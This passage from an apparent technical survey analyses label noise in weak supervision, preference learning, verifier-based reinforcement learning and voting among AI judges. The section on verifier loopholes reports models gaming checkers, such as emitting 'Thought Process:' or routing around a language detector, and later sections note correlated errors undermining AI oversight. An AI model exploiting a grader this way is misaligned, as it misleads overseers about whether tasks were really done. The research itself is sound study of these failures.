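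The filter is a small network that takes the supervisor's internal state as input and predicts whether the supervisor's answer is correct. It was trained on labelled questions from a different test, so the method still needs some correct labels. The filter scored a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time on these multiple-choice questions, 83% to 84% on mathematics problems, and 91% on chess puzzles. The internal state depends on the question and the supervisor's answer, so the supervisor's errors were far from random given the input.

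The students did not necessarily copy their supervisors' predictable errors. Qwen3-14B lost only one point by training on unfiltered labels instead of correct ones, even though its supervisor was wrong on nearly half the test questions. OLMo2-13B lost 6.5 points. Predictable errors can harm a student, and how much depends on how readily it learns them and how strongly it already favours the right answer.

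### How the explanations compare with independence

The explanations overlap, but they differ in what should happen when someone collects many more weak labels and trains on them for longer:

| Explanation | Main assumption | With many more weak labels | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | the student's input does not predict errors within a class | ranking keeps improving | gains despite predictable errors |
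| Expansion | wrong labels have many correctly labelled neighbours, which the student treats alike | gain lasts while the student treats neighbours alike | why pretrained students do so |
| Misfit and filtering | the student can express the truth but not all the errors | gain lasts if the model's limits are fixed | what a fully fine-tuned network filters out |
| Early correction | the student learns the truth before the errors | gain can disappear with overtraining | when to stop without correct labels |
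| Prior knowledge | the student already represents the right distinction | no definite prediction | how much labelling outweighs that knowledge |

Burns and colleagues saw a decline within a single pass over the training data. Independent errors do not easily explain this, because they would have kept averaging out, and neither does a fixed limit on what the student can express. Early correction explains it much better, perhaps with the student's prior knowledge giving it a good start. The film-review result is consistent with expansion and the molecule result with misfit, but both used simple classifiers on fixed features, where the student's limits stay the same throughout training.

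Only independence gives a guarantee about the whole ranking when the input doesn't determine the class. Lang and colleagues bound the number of classification errors in tasks where the input does determine the class, and Charikar and colleagues bound the squared error. A student can do well by either measure and still rank ambiguous examples in the wrong order.

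## Other kinds of supervision tested against the condition

The supervisors in the last section were mostly small models that labelled text for larger ones. Training labels also come from people, comparisons between pairs of answers, programs that check answers, later events and panels of AI models. Each source has its own typical mistakes, and the condition fails when a student could predict those mistakes from its input once the true class is known.

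### Human slips

Typing errors come close to satisfying the independence condition because they have nothing to do with the content of the record. Copying errors can satisfy it too, though with unequal flip rates. Suppose 20% of all examples are positive, and a faulty spreadsheet sort gives 10% of examples the label of another example chosen at random. A positive example that gets a random label has an 80% chance of getting a negative one, so ρ+ is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A negative example that gets a random label has a 20% chance of getting a positive one, so ρ− is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. J is therefore 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.9, and the ranking is preserved.

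If the sort only mixes up patients within each hospital, the noise is no longer class-conditional for a student that sees the hospital. A patient's noisy probability becomes 0.9η plus 0.1 times that hospital's share of positives. The effect on the ranking is small, though. If half of one hospital's patients are positive and 5% of another's are, only pairs whose clean probabilities are within 0.05 of each other can switch order.

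Most of the human errors that researchers have measured are systematic rather than random slips. The crowdworkers behind CIFAR-10N made mistakes that depended on the photograph, and experts writing database queries seem to do something similar. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of English questions paired with queries that should answer them, and had to correct 372 of the queries (62%). They attribute such errors to ambiguous questions and complex data, and a student can often detect ambiguity from the question itself. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. With so many wrong labels, random errors might also have reduced accuracy substantially, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came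 from the pattern of the errors.

Labelling errors that are more common on harder examples often leave the ranking intact, under the conditions that Menon and colleagues gave in 2016. Shared misconceptions are worse because they can make the wrong label the more common one. Suppose 70% of annotators falsely believe that the colour red makes bulls angry. A student that learns the noisy probabilities gives this statement a score of 0.7. An obscure true statement that only 60% of annotators recognise as true gets 0.6, so the student ranks the false one higher.

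Asking people to label the same examples twice helps separate random slips from firm misconceptions. If someone slips on 5% of labels at random, the two sets of labels will differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of examples. Someone with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer both times. High agreement therefore rules out frequent slips, but the labels may still be badly wrong.

### Preference comparisons

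Developers of language models often ask a person or another model which of two answers to a request is better. The student's input is the pair of answers, and the clean label is positive if the first is better. When the answers appear in random order and the labeller doesn't favour either position, the two flip rates are equal, because swapping the answers turns every positive into a negative. So if the noise is class-conditional, it is symmetric and preserves both the boundary and the ranking.

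Labellers can be expected to confuse two nearly equal answers more often than a brilliant one and a terrible one, which would violate independence. But as long as the flip rate for every pair stays below one half, the better answer still wins most of its comparisons, and a student that judges each pair separately learns the right order.

Uneven flip rates can even help. A reward model gives each answer a single score, s, and training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the label favours answer A over answer B is

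1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

A gap of 0.4 between the scores corresponds to a flip rate of 40%, and a gap of 2.2 to one of 10%. The student can therefore learn how close two items are from how often the labeller flips them. A constant flip rate of 10% would fit the model less well, because A and B, B and C, and A and C would all need a gap of 2.2, which is impossible for any set of scores.

A reward model can learn the wrong ranking even when most of the labels for every pair are correct. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. The labels favour A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores have the same order as the total number of wins. B wins 74% of its comparisons and A only 51%, so B gets the higher score. This can't happen if the flip rate falls as the gap in quality widens, because A would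 then beat C at least as often as B does.

Bias is a more serious problem. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.85 on the score scale, so that an unbiased labeller would prefer it 70% of the time. B is longer, and the labeller's preference for length adds 1.2 to its score. The labels now favour A only 41% of the time. The student can detect the length of both answers, so it learns the labeller's preference, and more labels only increase its confidence in the wrong order. A preference for confident wording would work the same way. Comparing answers of similar length removes the length bias from the labels, but a labeller may have other biases that nobody has thought to control for.

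Learned graders reward style in practice. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that trained a language model against a grader of reasoning steps. Rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the improvement in the grader's scores. The survey also cites work by Li, Kethireddy and Das on noisy preferences in reinforcement learning. When the errors depended on features of the examples, a leading noise-tolerant method deteriorated in some settings, and a method with no noise correction often did better.

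Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan published a corrected preference loss in 2024 under the name robust DPO. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of how much likelier training has made it, multiplied by a constant. If ℓ(A over B) is the ordinary loss when the label favours A, the corrected loss for a flip rate of ε is

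((1 − ε) · ℓ(A over B) − ε · ℓ(B over A)) / (1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO uses the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues, with the same flip rate ε in both directions. For ε = 0.2, this gives 1.33 times the loss for the recorded preference minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. In tests on generating positive film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, robust DPO withstood label noise better than ordinary DPO. Its error bound, for a simple class of models, grows as 1/(1 − 2ε).

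The correction restores the size of the gaps more than their order. With 20% random flips, even an answer that is certainly better wins only 80% of the time, so the target gap in ordinary training is at most ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In DPO, that gap controls how far the model moves from its starting point. A single ε can't undo a preference for length, since the correction treats every pair alike.

### Automatic checkers used as rewards

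In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each problem, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The false positive rate (ρ−) is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (ρ+) is the share of right answers it rejects. The true positive rate is 1 − ρ+, so J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

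It is easy to see why J has to be positive. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a share a of the answers are right. The average reward is then a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Subtracting this average gives

- (1 − a) · J for a right answer, on average;
- −a · J for a wrong one.

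If a quarter of the answers are right and the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, right answers gain 0.225 and wrong ones lose 0.075. If it accepts 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the signs switch and the model learns to be wrong. (GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.)

In the programming experiment from *Rate or Fate?* described earlier, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. The paper's theory predicts that noise only slows learning when J is above zero, with J = 0.5 roughly doubling the number of steps. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes produces a right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

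Other experiments suggest that extra training doesn't always make up for the noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the rewards of two small models on school mathematics problems and increased the number of answers per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more compute. One possible reason is that many training runs penalize moving away from the starting model. Noise scales down the pull of the reward by roughly J but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under a fixed penalty, training with noise ends at a strictly worse point.

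Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped the rewards on only 30%.

### Correcting the rewards

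El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

They tested this with reward models as verifiers and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, since that division would cancel the correction. These are accuracies on school mathematics problems, in per cent:

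| Reward model | FPR | FNR | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 59.2 |

On programming problems, where the verifier accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points. To estimate the verifier's error rates, the team set aside a fifth of the training problems and made wrong answers by altering right ones. A verifier may accept more of the model's own mistakes than of these artificial ones, so the actual false positive rates could be higher.

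After the group average is subtracted, the correction is the same as multiplying every reward by 1/J. It therefore gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty but can't change which answers training favours. With artificial error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, well above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. Removing noise can't by itself do better than having none, so the reward's extra weight probably helped too.

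Real verifiers violate the independence condition in several ways. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based checker on one mathematics test rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, most often in an unexpected language, format or notation, all of which the model can detect and change.

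Error rates that vary with the question matter less than error rates that vary with the answer. One verifier in the survey rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so if J is positive for each question, right answers still gain on wrong ones, though more slowly on hard problems.

A wrong answer key is more harmful, because it rejects right answers and accepts a particular wrong one. Zhu and Kang trained a model on keys made from its own earlier mistakes. They first had to remove the 16.4% of these keys that were actually correct, which had made earlier experiments look too encouraging. Training only on wrong keys gave accuracy nine points lower than training on correct ones. When half the keys were wrong, a forward correction with the true error rates gave no consistent improvement.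 Unlike random flips, which reward different wrong answers on different questions, these keys kept rewarding the kinds of mistake the model already tended to make.

### When the model learns which wrong answers pass

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training examples, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where the examples are fixed, so the verifier's error rates can change even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and no other wrong answers. If 5% of wrong answers initially contain the phrase, J is 0.85. If the model learns to include the phrase in every wrong answer, the false positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to −0.1.

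Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such loopholes into a checker for sums with long decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected right answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid the format. Even a rule that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

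Loopholes that accepted wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" passed and 0.6% when any answer containing "python" passed, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

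The outcome depends on what else the model does when it uses the word. Answers that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while answers with "python" contained a short program followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of answers containing a given phrase, which is how much better those answers score than their group under a perfect checker. Common phrases led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average disappeared before they could do harm.

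The starting error rate did not predict the outcome well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

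Models leave many real loopholes unused. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with weak software tests that passed some faulty programs. The share of reward that went to false positives didn't grow in any of three model families, although nearly half of that reward went to programs with real bugs. Language-model judges have been easier to exploit. In one case from *Checking the Checkers*, a model learned that its judge accepted stock openings, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

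A wrong answer that always passes has a higher expected reward than a right answer that passes 90% of the time, so it ranks higher. A supervised student would make the same ranking error. Reinforcement learning makes it worse because the model then produces more of these wrong answers.

### Labels from events that resolve later

Some labels record real outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a forecast came true. Whether such a label is noisy depends on what the student is meant to predict. If the target is repayment, a default caused by an unforeseeable job loss is correctly labelled, and such events are one reason η(x) lies between 0 and 1. If the target is whether the loan was sound when the bank made it, a sound loan that defaults through bad luck has the wrong label.

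Suppose 5% of sound borrowers and 60% of unsound ones default. Repayment is then a noisy label for soundness, with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.4. If luck is unrelated to anything in the application, the noise is class-conditional with J = 0.55, and a student trained on repayment ranks applicants correctly by soundness.

Now suppose a flood raises the default rate of sound borrowers on the coast to 30%, and the application includes an address. A coastal applicant who is 80% likely to be sound repays with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. An inland applicant who is 70% likely to be sound repays with probability 0.785, so the student ranks the two in the wrong order.

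The flood was random in the everyday sense that nobody could have predicted it from the applications, but every loan in the data was exposed to it. Given that it happened, an address predicts who defaulted, and a million more loans from that year would only confirm the pattern. Data from many years would help if floods strike different places. Illnesses and lost keys strike borrowers one at a time, so they average out within a single year.

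The outcome also has to be recorded in the data set. A bank might hear about most frauds against businesses but few of those against private customers. A student that has customer type as an input can then rank payments in the wrong order, for the same reason as with the disease register that missed more young patients than old ones.

Delays cause a similar error. Last month's borrowers have had little time to default, so a student given the loan date learns to rate recent loans as safe. Leaving out loans that are too recent solves this. Uneven reporting is harder to detect, because the missing events leave no trace in the data. Finding them requires a second source, such as an audit of a random sample.

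### Several AI supervisors

A natural remedy for an unreliable AI supervisor is to ask several and take a majority vote. If three supervisors are each wrong on 20% of examples and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. With nine such supervisors, the majority is wrong on 2%.

A noise-blind student doesn't need the vote if the errors are also independent of its input, because it already averages over examples. By the earlier estimate of 50/J² labels per group, single labels with a 20% error rate require 139 examples, while a vote of three requires 80 examples but 239 labels. If unlabelled examples are plentiful, it is better to have each supervisor label different ones.

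Neither method removes shared errors. Suppose each supervisor is wrong on 20% of examples, including 10% that every supervisor gets wrong, and that errors on the rest are independent. A majority vote of nine supervisors is then wrong on 10.1% of examples, and adding more supervisors cannot bring this below 10%. Voting can also increase the error rate on hard examples. If each of nine supervisors independently has a 60% chance of being wrong about an example, the majority is wrong 73% of the time.

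The crucial fact is therefore how often models share mistakes. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies alone would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently and chose evenly among the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their excess agreement is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, of the maximum possible excess. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

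Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and reached the same conclusion. It also found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested averaging on rough estimates of quantities from 15 models. Averaging 15 independent errors should shrink them by a factor of √15, or 3.87, but the models' consistent errors on each item did not shrink at all (a factor of 1.00). The random variation in each model's repeated answers was independent, so averaging could remove it. Errors in the answer key would also look like shared mistakes, but removing the 5.5% of items with suspect keys made little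 difference.

Models can also make the same mistakes on yes-or-no questions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems and all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time, barely better than guessing, to produce that many unanimous mistakes.

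Forecasting errors are also highly correlated, but the figures are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and contrasted it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three models all correctly gave a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be identical. So some of the 0.77 comes from the unpredictability of events, and a fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions.

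If n supervisors have equal error variance and every pair has the same error correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent supervisors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges carry about two effective votes. In this formula that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

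The supervisors' outputs alone can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that adding the same amount to every supervisor's error and subtracting it from the truth leaves their outputs unchanged. Methods that treat agreement as a sign of reliability, including Dawid and Skene's, are vulnerable to this problem. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) label steps of biological reasoning by majority vote and treat a label as more reliable when the voters agree on that step and on similar ones. Some votes come from a language-model judge given three different sets of background information. Others depend on whether models that continue from the step reach the known final answer. Agreement between these two kinds of vote is better evidence that a label is correct than agreement among the judge's three votes, which are more likely to share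 an error.

The table sets out how each kind of supervision fares.

| Supervision | What independence requires | Does it hold? | The ranking if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | mistakes unrelated to the content | roughly, for clerical slips; not for most errors that researchers have measured | often survives errors that grow with difficulty; shared misconceptions can reverse it |
| Preference comparisons | the same flip rate for close and lopsided pairs | no | survives if the rate stays below one half and falls as the gap widens; a bias towards length can reverse it |
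| Automatic checkers | acceptance depends only on correctness | rarely | right answers keep gaining if errors vary only by question and J stays positive; loopholes the model can find may reverse this |
| Later events | luck and reporting unrelated to the input | plausible for individual bad luck; not for common shocks or uneven reporting | can reverse when shocks or reporting rates vary with the input |
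| Several AI supervisors | the errors left after voting unrelated to the input | doubtful, since models share many mistakes | voting removes independent errors; shared ones can still reverse it |
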